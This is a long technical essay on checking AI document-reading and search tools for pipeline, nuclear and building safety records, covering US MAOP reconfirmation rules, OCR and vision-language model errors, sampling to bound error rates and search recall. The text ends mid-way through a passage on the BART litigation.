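Before 2019, an operator with poor records could often keep a pipeline in service. US rules allowed a pipeline built before July 1970 to run, without a pressure test, at the highest pressure it had reached in the five years before that date. After the San Bruno explosion, the NTSB asked PHMSA to abolish this "grandfather clause" and make operators pressure-test all the pipe it covered.

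Under section 192.624 of the federal pipeline rules, PHMSA instead requires operators to "reconfirm" the MAOP of an onshore steel transmission line if the records supporting it are not traceable, verifiable and complete and the line runs through a densely built-up place or another area where a rupture could do great harm. Operators must also reconfirm the MAOP of many grandfathered lines, regardless of their records, if the lines run at 30% or more of the steel's specified minimum yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently.

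The current text, in eCFR's *Maximum allowable operating pressure reconfirmation* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations), offers six methods:

1. Test the pipe under pressure and verify its material records.
2. Lower the permitted pressure, based on what the line actually ran at in the five years before October 2019.
3. Carry out an engineering critical assessment, a detailed analysis of the pipe's strength and flaws.
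4. Replace the pipe.
5. Make a smaller reduction, combined with extra patrols and leak surveys, if a rupture would affect only a small area.
6. Use another technology, after notifying PHMSA and justifying the analysis.

The arithmetic behind the pressure test is simple:

MAOP = test pressure ÷ the greater of 1.25 and a factor for the type of location

If the test pressure must be divided by 1.25, a test at 720 psi supports an MAOP of 576 psi. If a tool misreads the test pressure as 780 psi, the calculated MAOP rises to 624 psi. The operator could then run the line 48 psi above its proper limit, even though the arithmetic is correct and a real test form is on file. A plausible error like this is more dangerous than misreading the pressure as 120 psi, because an engineer would immediately notice the resulting MAOP of 96 psi.

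Lowering the pressure can also be expensive, because the operator can then move less gas. With the same factor, a line that ran at 500 psi before October 2019 drops to 400 psi. Operators must finish the work on half of the affected mileage by July 3, 2028 and on all of it by July 2, 2035, with some allowance for segments that come under the rule later. PG&E told PHMSA that the whole proposed rule, which included reconfirmation, would cost it $578 million up front and $222 million a year. PHMSA had estimated $47 million a year for the entire industry.

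These costs give operators a strong reason to accept old documents as good enough, and a manager will naturally be pleased with an AI tool that accepts most test forms. The first error rate to measure is therefore how often the tool accepts a form that an experienced records engineer would reject. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because a tool can score well on thousands of easy forms and still accept most of the doubtful ones.

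Comparing records is a more promising job for AI in the same process. PHMSA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Gas Transmission Final Rule* (2020) advises operators to compare the records behind their MAOP with histories of repairs, leaks and replacements, and with measurements from inspection devices that travel inside the pipe. A person can do this for one segment in an afternoon but not easily for a whole network. A tool that lists every mismatch, such as a wall thickness in the file that differs from the measured one, shows engineers where to look without having to determine which figure is right.

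Operators must also keep the records of their reconfirmation work, including investigations and analyses, for the life of the pipeline. The rule doesn't mention AI, but if a search tool helped an operator conclude that it had good records for a segment, the search seems to be part of the investigation. Nobody will be able to rerun a 2026 model in 2060, so it is prudent to keep the question, the list of documents found, the answer and the tool's version.

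### Older tests and the 2025 correction

Segment 12 also has a 1968 test form, which is held to a different standard of detail because it predates the federal pipeline safety rules of August 19, 1970. One of those rules, section 192.517(a), lists what a pressure test record must contain, including the test medium, pressure, duration and readings, the responsible people, and any leaks or failures.

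In October 2022 PHMSA wrote in a letter of interpretation that operators needed all of these details even for the older tests, but it has since withdrawn the letter as a mistake. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2025), published in July and effective October 9, amended the rule so that an operator need not have every listed item for a test made before August 19, 1970. PHMSA argued mainly that Congress has barred it from applying new initial testing standards to existing pipelines.

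The Pipeline Safety Trust, a public interest group, petitioned PHMSA to reconsider and suspend the correction, and PHMSA (2025) opened the matter to comment. The industry supported the correction. The American Gas Association's *Comments in Response to Direct Final Rule* (2025) traced the disputed wording through nearly a decade of drafts. In 2018 the advisory committee approved a version that referred only to records needed "at the time of construction". The 2019 final rule dropped those words and added "including records required by § 192.517(a)". According to the Association, PHMSA never fully explained this change.

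The Association takes this as proof that the added phrase was only an example and that PHMSA never meant to cover older tests. But an unexplained change is weak evidence of intent, and PHMSA's staff read the phrase the other way in 2022. The statutory argument is stronger. Neither argument settles the engineering question, because a 1968 form without a test duration leaves an engineer less certain about the pipe, whatever Congress allowed PHMSA to require.

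The new wording was still in the regulations on August 6, 2026. PHMSA had promised guidance on what an older test record must contain, but there seems to be none yet. An AI tool that checks every form against the full list will wrongly reject the 1968 form for a missing item, while one that accepts every form from before August 1970 will include some that fail the general standard, which still applies. The older form must still be traceable to a particular piece of pipe, have some separate confirmation, and show that the test was finished.

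PHMSA issued two more documents on the section in April 2026. An amendment, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), only corrected a paragraph number. A proposal, also titled *Pipeline Safety* (2026), matters more. Operators who reconfirm a line by pressure test must currently also test the pipe cut out where crews attach the test equipment. PHMSA wants to drop this requirement where the operator already has TVC records of the material, because it considers the test redundant and never meant to require it. As of early August, the proposal had not changed the rule.

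PHMSA expects no harm to safety, and for good records that is probably right. But when the records might be wrong, a duplicate test can reveal that the steel in the ground differs from what the file describes. If the proposal becomes final, more will depend on the decision that a record is traceable, verifiable and complete, and there will be one less physical check to catch an AI tool's error in making that decision.

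### Does an AI output meet the standard?

Suppose a tool has read the 1991 form and entered 720 psi for segment 12 in a database, with no link to the form. Under PHMSA's definition, the entry is not traceable because nobody can clearly connect it to original information. It may well be correct, but an engineer who doubts it has to search the archive again, and if the form has gone missing, there is nothing to check the entry against.

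A link fixes this only if it leads to the right page of the right revision and is kept when someone exports the database to a spreadsheet. Even then, the value is still a transcription, like one typed by a clerk, so PHMSA's warning about transcribed records applies. A link also can't supply information missing from the form. If the crew in 1991 wrote "north section" and no milepost, the tool can quote the form exactly and still have no basis for assigning the test to segment 12.

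AI tools are most likely to mislead in verification. A common way to raise confidence in an extracted value is to run the model twice, or to run two different models, and accept the value if the results match. A match doesn't confirm the value, because both runs read the same scan of a single document.

Suppose an operator uses a model to read 1,000 forms. On 20 of them, the ink is so worn that any model reads the same wrong digit. On another 10, a single run makes a random mistake, so one run produces 30 errors. Running the model twice and sending every disagreement to a person removes nearly all the random mistakes, which makes it well worth doing. But the 20 shared errors remain, and the database now shows them as confirmed.

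A second source can expose an error only if it arose separately from the step where the error occurred:

| Proposed confirmation | Separate document? | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Second run of the same model on the same scan | No | Random misreadings |
| Different model on the same scan | No | Misreadings peculiar to one model |
| New scan of the same paper | No | Damage from the first scan |
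| Database entry that a clerk typed from the form | No | Some misreadings, but no errors on the form itself |
| Pressure chart from the same test | Yes | A wrong pressure on the form |
| Laboratory test of a pipe sample | Yes | A wrong grade of steel in the file |

The clerk's entry may look like a separate document, because a person typed it years ago into another system and it agrees with the form. It can help settle whether a faint digit is a 2 or an 8, since the clerk may have seen the paper when it was fresh, but it can't show that the crew wrote down the right pressure. Before counting two documents as separate, somebody has to find out whether one came from the other, and a language model that has only the text often can't determine this.

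PHMSA's rule on affidavits suggests that a model's own statement can't count as a witness statement, because the signer must have watched the test and signed at the time. A summary written in 2026 about a test in 1991 meets neither requirement.

A summary can also make an incomplete record look finished. For example, a crew might note a start at 9:10, a leak at 9:40 and a restart at 11:00 on a test form, but make no final entry. "Segment 12 was pressure-tested in 1991 at 720 psi" fairly describes most of the page, but omits the crucial fact that the crew recorded no successful result. A tool that extracts values from test forms should therefore also extract the evidence that the test ended successfully, and mark the result as incomplete if it finds none.

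PHMSA advises taking a more conservative approach for records that are "unknown or unknowable." An AI tool may therefore leave a field blank, but it may not fill the field with a plausible guess.

### Other standards: nuclear plants and tall buildings

US nuclear plants work under a broader system than TVC, which mostly describes the evidence behind a particular value. Nuclear quality assurance also covers how people create, check and change documents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50* sets out 18 criteria for a plant's quality program that apply to activities affecting safety-related equipment, according to the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*. Three of the criteria bear directly on AI tools.

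The design control criterion requires a plant to carry its design requirements correctly into drawings, specifications and procedures. People other than the original designers must check the design, and changes need controls as strict as those for the original design. If an engineer takes a valve's pressure rating from an AI answer and uses it in a design calculation, the answer becomes a design input, and the check must cover the rating as well as the arithmetic.

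The document control criterion requires authorized staff to review and approve documents, including changes, before release. It also requires workers to have the right version where they do the job. A search index that keeps old revisions can undermine these controls without anyone noticing. For example, the plant's document system may offer only revision 7 of a procedure, while the index still holds revisions 4 to 6 and returns whichever one best matches the question.

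The plant must keep quality records that give enough evidence of the work affecting quality, and it must be able to identify and retrieve them. Inspection and test records must show who recorded the data, what they observed, the result and whether it was acceptable. A plant that relied only on an AI search to find these records would therefore need to know how many the search misses.

A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.9, requires information that a plant gives the NRC, or must keep under NRC rules, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". PHMSA's standard has lacked such an accuracy requirement since PHMSA removed "reliable". The NRC duty falls on the company that holds the license, so the company is responsible for a licensing document even if a language model drafted it.

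The NRC is revising many of its rules, and Executive Order 14300 set a November 2026 deadline for the final versions, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In July 2026 the agency proposed letting plants choose a new quality assurance framework in line with international practice (NRC, 2026). A plant that builds its AI checks around particular paragraph numbers may have to rewrite those checks, but any serious quality system is likely to keep independent review and version control.

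England took another approach after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who led a government review of building regulations, found that the people responsible for tall buildings often lacked basic information about how the buildings had been constructed and altered. She recommended a "golden thread", a digital record kept from a building's design through its occupation. Rules under the Building Safety Act 2022 now require one for higher-risk buildings, mainly blocks of flats at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The information must be electronic, accurate, up to date and secure, and must provide a "single source of truth". Under government guidance, it should also show who changed what, when and why.

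This is compatible with TVC's call for at least two separate documents, because the two ideas apply at different stages. An operator needs several documents to establish what is true, and then one controlled place where everyone looks up the result. AI tools can damage both. If a tool saves its own summaries of fire-door inspections in a second database, staff have two places to look, which will eventually disagree. If it deletes three old surveys because the register already gives the answer, the building manager can no longer check that answer. A sound arrangement keeps the surveys, links the register to them and doesn't store summaries as if they were records.

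### The EU AI Act and official advice

None of the rules above mentions language models. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates each AI system directly, according to the purpose its maker intends. Annex III lists purposes that make a system "high-risk". The maker of such a system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, provide for logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy.

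Point 2 of that annex covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A search tool at a gas network or a power station falls within one of these sectors. Railways and oil pipelines are not on the list, although other parts of the Act deal with AI in regulated rail equipment.

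It is harder to say whether the tool is a "safety component", but on the more natural reading of the Act, an ordinary document-search tool is not one and so is not high-risk. The Act's explanatory recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that *directly* protect it or the people around it, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. A failed document search is usually less direct, because a person decides what to do before an accident can happen. However, the Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a broad reading of that could cover a search tool that misses the only drawing showing a live gas line.

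The smaller the person's role, the closer the tool comes to performing a safety function. A tool sold to tell a permit office whether anyone is still working on a pump is much closer to that than one sold to find manuals. The classification depends on intended purpose, so the maker's instructions and advertising count.

Under Article 6(3), a system that fits Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exceptions cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work that a person has already completed, the detection of departures from earlier decision patterns, and preparatory tasks. The recitals' examples of preparatory work include indexing, searching and text processing, which closely match what a document-search tool does. A tool that supplies the pressure figure for a safety calculation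 fits these exceptions less well, because the figure largely determines the result. Under the 2024 text, a maker who relies on an exception must document its reasons and register the system.

Under the same text, the high-risk rules for Annex III apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check the current consolidated version for the binding date. A more important provision gives an operator the legal duties of an AI system's maker if the operator changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A utility could do this by letting a general search assistant it already has clear work permits.

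Official advice from other bodies is less specific about records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in September 2025. It is a technical report, not a safety standard, and its recommendations don't represent a consensus of member states. Its topics include data quality, human factors, explainability and "graded and risk informed approaches". In nuclear safety, a graded approach means making controls stricter as the likelihood and consequences of a failure increase.

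In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep people in charge with a safe fallback if the AI fails. They also warn against using language models to make safety decisions. The guidance mostly doesn't cover a tool that only reads archived documents, but it does apply when an engineer copies an alarm limit from the tool's answer into a control system.

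### Three levels of use

An operator does better to grade each use of a record tool than the tool as a whole, because the same assistant can find a manual and supply a figure for a pressure calculation. The grade should depend on what could happen if the output were wrong and nobody checked the source record. The EU classifies AI by system, and most operators approve software by product, which is too coarse for record tools.

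Three levels cover most cases. No regulator has adopted this grading, but the checks follow from the standards above and the accidents in the previous section.

| Level | Use of the output | Minimum checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pointer to a document that a person will open | Test the search with records known to exist. Show which collections it covered. Confirm that links open the current revision. Require the person to read the document before acting. |
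| 2 | A summary used to plan work | Do everything in level 1. Link each statement that affects the work to a passage, and have the planner read those passages. Compare the summary with a list of facts that this type of job always needs. Have the staff who maintain the equipment review the plan. |
| 3 | A value that enters a calculation, permit or register | Do everything in level 1. Have a person read each value from the source record before seeing the tool's result. Confirm it with a separate document or mark it unverified. Check the asset, date, units and revision. Have an authorized person approve it, and store the link and the previous value. |

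The question about segment 12 can fall into any of these levels. If an engineer asks for the latest pressure test, opens the 1991 form and reads 720, the tool serves as a pointer, and a bad result will usually waste some time. If a planner uses a summary of the segment's history to decide where a crew will dig, an omission can put people in danger, as it did at Merrimack Valley. If the tool's "720" goes straight into the MAOP formula, everyone who later relies on the resulting limit of 576 psi depends on the tool's single reading of a scan.

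A list of documents is a level 1 pointer only when somebody uses it to find something. If the user relies on a document's absence from the list, the tool has supplied a conclusion. A negative answer that would allow work to start or equipment to run therefore belongs in level 3. The belief that pump A had no open permits preceded the explosion at Piper Alpha. A negative answer has no source record to read, so checking it means searching another way, such as by looking at the permit office's own board and at the pump.

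Level 1 also fails if people stop opening the documents. Users' growing confidence in the Ontario assistant is a reason to expect this. An operator can measure this by logging how often users follow a link before they close the answer. If most users don't, they are using the tool at level 2 or 3 regardless of the procedure, and the operator should add the missing checks or switch off the written answers and show only the documents.

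At level 2 the planner reads the passages behind a summary, but this can't reveal facts the summary left out, so the level also needs a list of facts to check for, written before anyone sees the tool's answer. For work on a gas main, the list might include every connected pipe and instrument, open permits, earlier leaks, temporary repairs and the date of the last survey. The review by maintenance staff, whose signature was missing when the Merrimack Valley project went ahead, is meant to catch anything the list misses.

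Level 3 is practical if a company grades values individually, since no company can have a person read every value in two million scanned documents. Perhaps only five or six fields on a test form affect a pressure limit, and only some pipelines need the calculation this year. If a second reading takes three minutes, 10,000 values take 500 hours, or about three months' work for one person. That is expensive, but it costs much less than a new pressure-testing program, and the tool has still saved the time needed to find the forms. The remaining values can stay in the database as unverified extracts, which people can search but not use in calculations.

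Some operators will want to relax level 3 once a tool has a good record, by checking only a sample of its values. That's reasonable for fields where a mistake would only waste money, but harder to defend for a pressure limit or an isolation point, because a low average error rate doesn't protect people near a pipe whose recorded value is wrong. A tool that misreads one value in a thousand would still put about ten wrong values among those 10,000.

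Outputs also tend to move up a level without anyone deciding that they should. A planner copies "720 psi" from a summary into a spreadsheet, where it belongs to level 2. Six months later, an engineer who has never used the AI tool uses the figure in a calculation. The best defense is to put the label "AI extract, not verified" and a link to the form in the column next to the value, and to have the calculation software reject any input with that label.

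## Checking the scanned and indexed collection

The label "AI extract, not verified" and the link beside it are useful only if the source form is in the collection and the software has read it correctly. Operators need to check both before they test the tool, because testers often write their questions and answers from the same scans. If nobody scanned segment 12's 1991 form, the tester finds only the 1968 form, writes down 680 psi as the right answer, and marks the tool correct when it gives the same figure.

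### Counting the records

Counting the scans to check that none are missing requires a list made without looking at them, such as a box list, a microfilm reel index or a drawing register. eCFR's *Electronic Records Management* (2009), as it stood in July 2026, requires US federal agencies to make such an inventory before they digitize permanent paper records. The inventory must include known gaps and items on other media, such as a disc in a paper folder. Agencies must then account for every record on the list, compare the originals with the scans, and look for related notes and envelopes. Private operators don't have to follow the rule, but it is a sensible model.

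The operator can compare the counts at each stage. Suppose a box list shows 412 folders. The contractor delivers 409 files with 61,200 page images, the OCR software finds text on 60,150 of them, and the index holds 405 documents. Three folders never reached the scanner, perhaps because an engineer had borrowed them. The 1,050 pages without text may be blank backs, or they may be faint test forms that a text search won't find. Four files didn't load, perhaps because of a password. Somebody has to explain each difference, folder by folder. Matching totals aren't enough, because a folder scanned twice can hide the absence of another.

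The federal standards for paper don't cover microfilm or microfiche, and many Diablo Canyon documents passed through those formats. Staff can check these by comparing the number of frames with the reel index. Box lists omit papers that never reached the records department. In the Merrimack Valley case, some of the books that showed the sensing lines were in technicians' vehicles. The people who maintain the equipment should therefore look at the inventory and point out what is missing.

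Later search tests can't make up for a poor count. The elusion test, for example, samples only scanned records that a search did not return, so it can't find records that nobody scanned.

### The Xerox scanners that changed numbers

A complete set of sharp scans can still contain wrong numbers. In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German computer scientist, scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre. In the copy, a room labelled 14 square metres was much larger than the room next to it, which was about 22 square metres. He had switched OCR off, so the error was in the image itself. His report, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, also shows a cost table in which a 65 had become an 85. He noticed the change because the figures should have been in ascending order.

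To save space, the machines cut each page into small patches, stored one copy of any patches that looked alike, and reused that copy across the page, so a small but readable 6 could come out as a sharp 8. One machine model made the same mistakes every time, while another made different ones on each run.

The Xerox support staff Kriesel contacted didn't know this could happen. According to a correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, the company first said that the problem affected scans but not photocopies, and that users had to change two settings to reproduce it. Kriesel then reproduced it with the settings Xerox recommended. Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could change numbers in every compression mode, and began releasing patches that August. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed a patch, and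 Xerox had no central list of its customers.

An operator who compared the OCR text with these scans could have found perfect agreement. Finding the error required checking the original paper or whether the numbers made sense. Scans from roughly 2005 to 2013 may still be in infrastructure archives. The affected files used an image format called JBIG2, which Germany's federal information security office banned for archiving in March 2015. JBIG2 also has a lossless mode, and Kriesel blames Xerox's software rather than the format, but the US federal rule does not include JBIG2 in its list of permitted compression methods. Software can list the PDF files that use JBIG2, and staff can compare the safety-critical numbers in those files with the paper originals, if they still exist.

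### Text that the software cannot read

Many newer tools read pages with a vision-language model, which takes in an image and writes text. Traditional OCR identifies characters with little or no knowledge of the language. The newer models are much better with blurred text. In *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of text in everyday scenes, a small vision-language model trained for the task scored 0.73 out of 1 on a set that included blurred images, while two common OCR programs scored 0.30 and 0.16.

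However, these models also write text that isn't on the page. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of software on 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from microfilm of Uruguay's military dictatorship. They used only models that can run locally, which a plant would need if it kept its documents on site. The most accurate model got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, but its average across all pages was 11.17% because it failed badly on some of them. A low median error rate is therefore a poor guide to the worst pages, which in an engineering archive may be the oldest test forms.

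Some models skipped whole passages. Others got stuck repeating text, often at the long rows of dots common on printed forms. Several added names to lists that were legible. Although instructed to mark unreadable text as illegible, most models wrote plausible words instead.

Models can also "correct" text they can see clearly. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, altered about 5% of the characters on clean, computer-generated pages and gave them to 15 systems. The model olmOCR, which was built for reading documents, restored the original word in 59% of its mistakes on scrambled English words. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Gemini-3-Flash and both traditional OCR programs.

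Scrambling some words on a page also led the models to misread words that had not been altered. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of words on clean pages, so a trial on clean pages alone would have shown no difference between them. On pages with scrambled words, Gemini-3-Flash misread 0.41% of the unaltered words and Qwen3.5-4B misread 2.18%.

This experiment used ordinary prose, so it doesn't give an error rate for valve tags or pressures. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Reading or Guessing?*, where they altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic editions. All five vision-language models strayed further from the page than the traditional programs did. Adjustments that helped in one language often made results worse in the other, so an operator should test any proposed fix on its own documents.

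He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, trained a model to follow a rule that operators could adopt. The model keeps clear characters, keeps but marks those that are partly hidden and still recognizable, and leaves a space for the rest. A form with an unreadable middle digit would give "7_0 psi", so an engineer would know to check the paper original. Their small model beat the much larger GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on damaged documents, so training can reduce guessing at unreadable characters.

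A simple test is to copy 50 forms, black out the pressure on each copy, and count how often the tool still reports one. Any pressure it reports reading there is invented. Running a traditional OCR program alongside the model also helps. If the two disagree, that is a good reason to send the page to a person, though a value they agree on may still be wrong. Gardella and colleagues found that different models often produced different made-up words for the same unreadable patch.

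### Tables, units and equipment tags

A model can read every digit in a table correctly and still attach a value to the wrong row. *TableVista* (2026) examined 100 table errors by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. Only 4% came from misreading text alone, while 32% came from losing track of where a value belonged. *TABVERSE* (2026) found that models often chose a plausible value from the right column but the wrong row. In a table of pressure tests, a model making this error might report segment 21's pressure as segment 12's. The number appears in the table and the link opens the right page, so the checker has to trace the value back to its row label to catch the error.

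Units are easy to lose because they often appear once, at the top of a column. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) checked 9,481 facts on 859 pages of financial documents. One program, MinerU2.5, got 98.8% of the numbers right but only 54% of the currency signs and scale words such as "million". The same kind of mistake on a pressure test form could turn 720 kPa, which is about 104 psi, into 720 psi. Decimal marks can also change. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) lists swaps between "1,234.56" and "1.234,56" among the common faults in scanned or hand-typed tables, along with shifted rows, merged cells and stray marks.

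The database should therefore store the number, the unit and the original wording separately. Software can then reject values outside a sensible range for that type of pipe, but this won't catch a plausible error such as 780 for 720.

A model that gets most single values right can still leave errors on many pages. The best model in *FinCriticalED* got 97.2% of the facts right. With an average of 11 facts per page, and if errors occurred at random, about 27% of pages would contain at least one error. Financial experts who reviewed pages from six other models found a critical error on 16% to 75% of them.

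Equipment tags need their own check because a misread tag puts a correct record in the wrong asset's history. OCR can easily confuse O with 0, I with 1 and B with 8. Comparing every tag with the asset register catches tags that aren't in it. But if the software reads pump "P-101A" as "P-101B" and both exist, the tag will still match, so the check should also compare the location or serial number on the page with the register. Staff shouldn't simply delete unmatched tags, because some will belong to equipment that nobody registered, like most of the drain at Carmont.

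### Drawings and handwriting

AI tools read the words on drawings much better than they interpret the lines. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models answered up to 95% of text questions correctly, including questions about sheet numbers, scales and dates. The models were worse at counting doors, which appear as symbols on floor plans, as valves do on piping diagrams. Gemini 3 Pro, the best at counting, got the exact number of doors on only 39% of 120 floor plans.

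Later models still had trouble with large sheets. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 engineering drawings. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 53% correctly. In a sample of errors, 12% came from misreading local detail and 47% from misunderstanding how parts of the drawing related to one another. *Enginuity* (2026) found a similar gap with diagrams from US military manuals. Models located 61% to 87% of the components, but their answers to open questions scored 2.6 to 3.2 out of 5.

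Part of the problem is image size. The federal rule requires at least 400 pixels per inch for drawings, which makes 3 mm lettering nearly 50 pixels high. If the AI tool shrinks a 36-inch-wide sheet from 14,400 pixels to 2,000 before reading it, the letters end up about 7 pixels high. In *Hawkeye*, accuracy on real-world images began to fall at about 20 pixels, though clean digital text stayed readable down to about 5. Operators should therefore ask what size of image the model receives. Li and colleagues found that adding four overlapping close-ups to the image of the whole sheet raised the average score of four models from 36% to 49%.

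For now, it makes sense to use AI to find drawings by their title blocks and tags, and to have a person work out what connects to what.

Handwriting matters because it often records how the installed equipment differs from the design. A crew may cross out a valve on the print and write "moved 2 m north" beside it. The Uruguayan archive contains many handwritten notes, but Gardella and colleagues' scores don't separate them from the typed text. An operator can have staff transcribe a hundred or so of its own handwritten notes and compare their transcriptions with the tool's. Until the tool does well on that test, a person should check any page with handwriting before anyone relies on it.

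### Keeping old revisions out of current answers

Nothing on a superseded drawing shows that it is out of date unless somebody stamped it after its replacement was issued. The index therefore has to take each document's status from the document control register. Every passage needs that status attached, not just every file, because splitting a 40-page procedure separates most of the text from the revision number on page 1.

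The latest revision of a drawing may not show what is currently installed. For example, revision C may show the valves as they are today, while revision D shows a change that engineers have approved but crews haven't made. The index therefore needs a status for each revision, such as "as-built" or "issued for construction", and a link to any change notices that the drawing doesn't yet include. Ordinary searches should leave out old revisions, but the collection should keep them, because someone investigating a 1991 repair needs the drawing that the crew used. These steps don't resolve disagreements between two current documents.

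To test the index, staff can choose 50 documents that have several revisions and ask the tool about something that changed between revisions of each one. Every answer should come from the revision that applies. Staff can then issue a dummy revision and time how long the tool keeps using the old one. If the index updates only overnight, a crew could work from an outdated drawing for most of a day.

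Most of these faults give the user no warning:

| Fault in the collection | What the user sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody scanned the record | "No record found", or an older record presented as the latest | Match scans to the inventory, item by item |
| The page has no searchable text | Nothing, because searches never return it | Count the pages without text |
| The scanner changed a digit | A sharp, readable, wrong number | Compare the scan with the paper |
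| The model filled in unreadable text | A plausible value with a working link | Black out known values and see whether the tool supplies them |
| A value came from the wrong row | A real value that belongs to another asset | Trace the value to its row label |
| The unit is wrong or missing | The right digits at the wrong scale | Store the unit with the number and check the range |
| The software misread a tag | A gap in one asset's history and a stray record in another's | Compare the tag and location with the asset register |
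| The index lacks revision status | A clear drawing that doesn't match the equipment | Compare the index with the document register |

### How many fields to check

To estimate how many errors remain, staff draw fields at random, read each one from the source record without first seeing the tool's value, and compare the two. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random fields are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

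(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were higher, a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time.

A sample of 300 fields with no errors therefore allows an error rate of up to 1%, or 500 wrong values in a database of 50,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000 fields, also with no errors, and would still allow up to 50 wrong values. If the sample contains one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and with two errors it becomes 6.3. One error in 300 fields gives a bound of about 1.6%.

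The formula works only if the fields are chosen at random from the whole batch. Errors cluster on bad pages, so 300 fields from 15 forms are much weaker evidence than one field from each of 300 forms.

The federal rule lets agencies visually inspect ten records or 10% of each batch, whichever is larger. For a batch of 50,000, this means 5,000 records, and if all of them pass, the upper bound on the share of bad records is 0.06%. For a batch of 100, it means ten records, and about a quarter of the batch could still be bad even if all ten pass. The inspection covers image quality, not the text that software later extracts, since the rule doesn't require OCR.

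A single sample across all fields can miss errors in the few fields that matter most. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 values are test pressures. A random sample of 300 will contain about six of them. If the tool has misread one pressure in ten, there is a 53% chance that all six are correct, and the batch could pass with 100 wrong pressures.

Operators should therefore sample safety-critical fields separately, or check all of them, as level 3 already requires for values that go into a calculation, permit or register. Sampling is better suited to fields that help people find a record, such as titles, dates and tags. Operators should also sample microfilm, carbon copies and drawings as separate groups, because a good result on clean typed pages can hide a bad one on film.

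### When a batch fails

Correcting only the errors in the sample leaves any errors in the rest of the batch uncorrected. Staff should first stop the batch's extracted values from being used in calculations and put a warning on its search results. They can keep the images available unless the images are at fault. Then they need to find what the errors have in common, such as a scanner, a contractor, a type of film or a software version. Other batches that share this factor are suspect, even if they passed.

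Under the federal rule, if 1% or more of the inspected records fail, the agency must find the source and extent of the errors, correct or redo the affected records, and inspect again. Below 1%, it must still find the cause and fix the affected records. The 1% threshold is too high for safety-critical values. In a set of 1,000 test pressures, it equals ten pipe segments with wrong pressures, and one should be enough to start the search for a cause.

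The repair depends on where the error arose. Staff rescan a bad image, have a different program or a person reread misread text, and correct a wrong revision label from the document register. If the paper is missing or unreadable, they leave the field blank or keep its "not verified" label. They then draw a new sample, since they have already corrected the errors in the old one.

Somebody also has to find out who used the bad values. They can use the tool's logs to identify which answers drew on the batch, and the engineers who received those answers can check their calculations and permits.

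Federal agencies may destroy some paper originals once they have validated the scans. Operators would do better to keep the originals of their safety-critical records, even after a batch of scans passes validation. The Xerox bug went unnoticed for eight years, and anyone who had thrown away the originals by then could no longer prove what the numbers had been.

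## Testing whether the search finds every record that matters

A search can miss a relevant record even when the collection is complete and readable. Users can't report a record they never see, so recall needs its own test.

The most dangerous search result is "No records found", because someone in a hurry will take it to mean that no record exists. If a search for a valve's repairs finds nothing, the valve may never have been repaired, or the repair report may use the valve's old number. Even when a search does return results, the report may be missing because it ranked eleventh and the tool shows only ten.

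A partly successful search can be just as misleading. In a large collection, almost any sensible query finds something useful. The information scientist Don Swanson warned in 1960 that this creates an illusion that little remains hidden, which he called the "fallacy of abundance", as Blair recounts in *STAIRS Redux* (1996). Blair also mentions a utility that had to shut down four nuclear reactors, losing $2 million a day in revenue, because its retrieval system couldn't find important safety manuals and drawings quickly and reliably.

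### What the lawyers missed

The best-known measurement of low recall comes from a lawsuit over the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART). In the late 1970s the City of San Francisco was suing the contractors that had built the system for cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested how well the defense could search its own documents. A confidentiality agreement kept Blair and Maron from naming the case, but Blair later identified it in an interview for *Text retrieval* (Bauman, 1994).

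One of the 13 issues in the suit was a train accident. Friedlander (1975), in *Transportation*, reports that on October 2, 1972, a crystal oscillator in BART's automatic control system sent a train the wrong speed command, and the train overran Fremont station. Four people were hurt, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit*.

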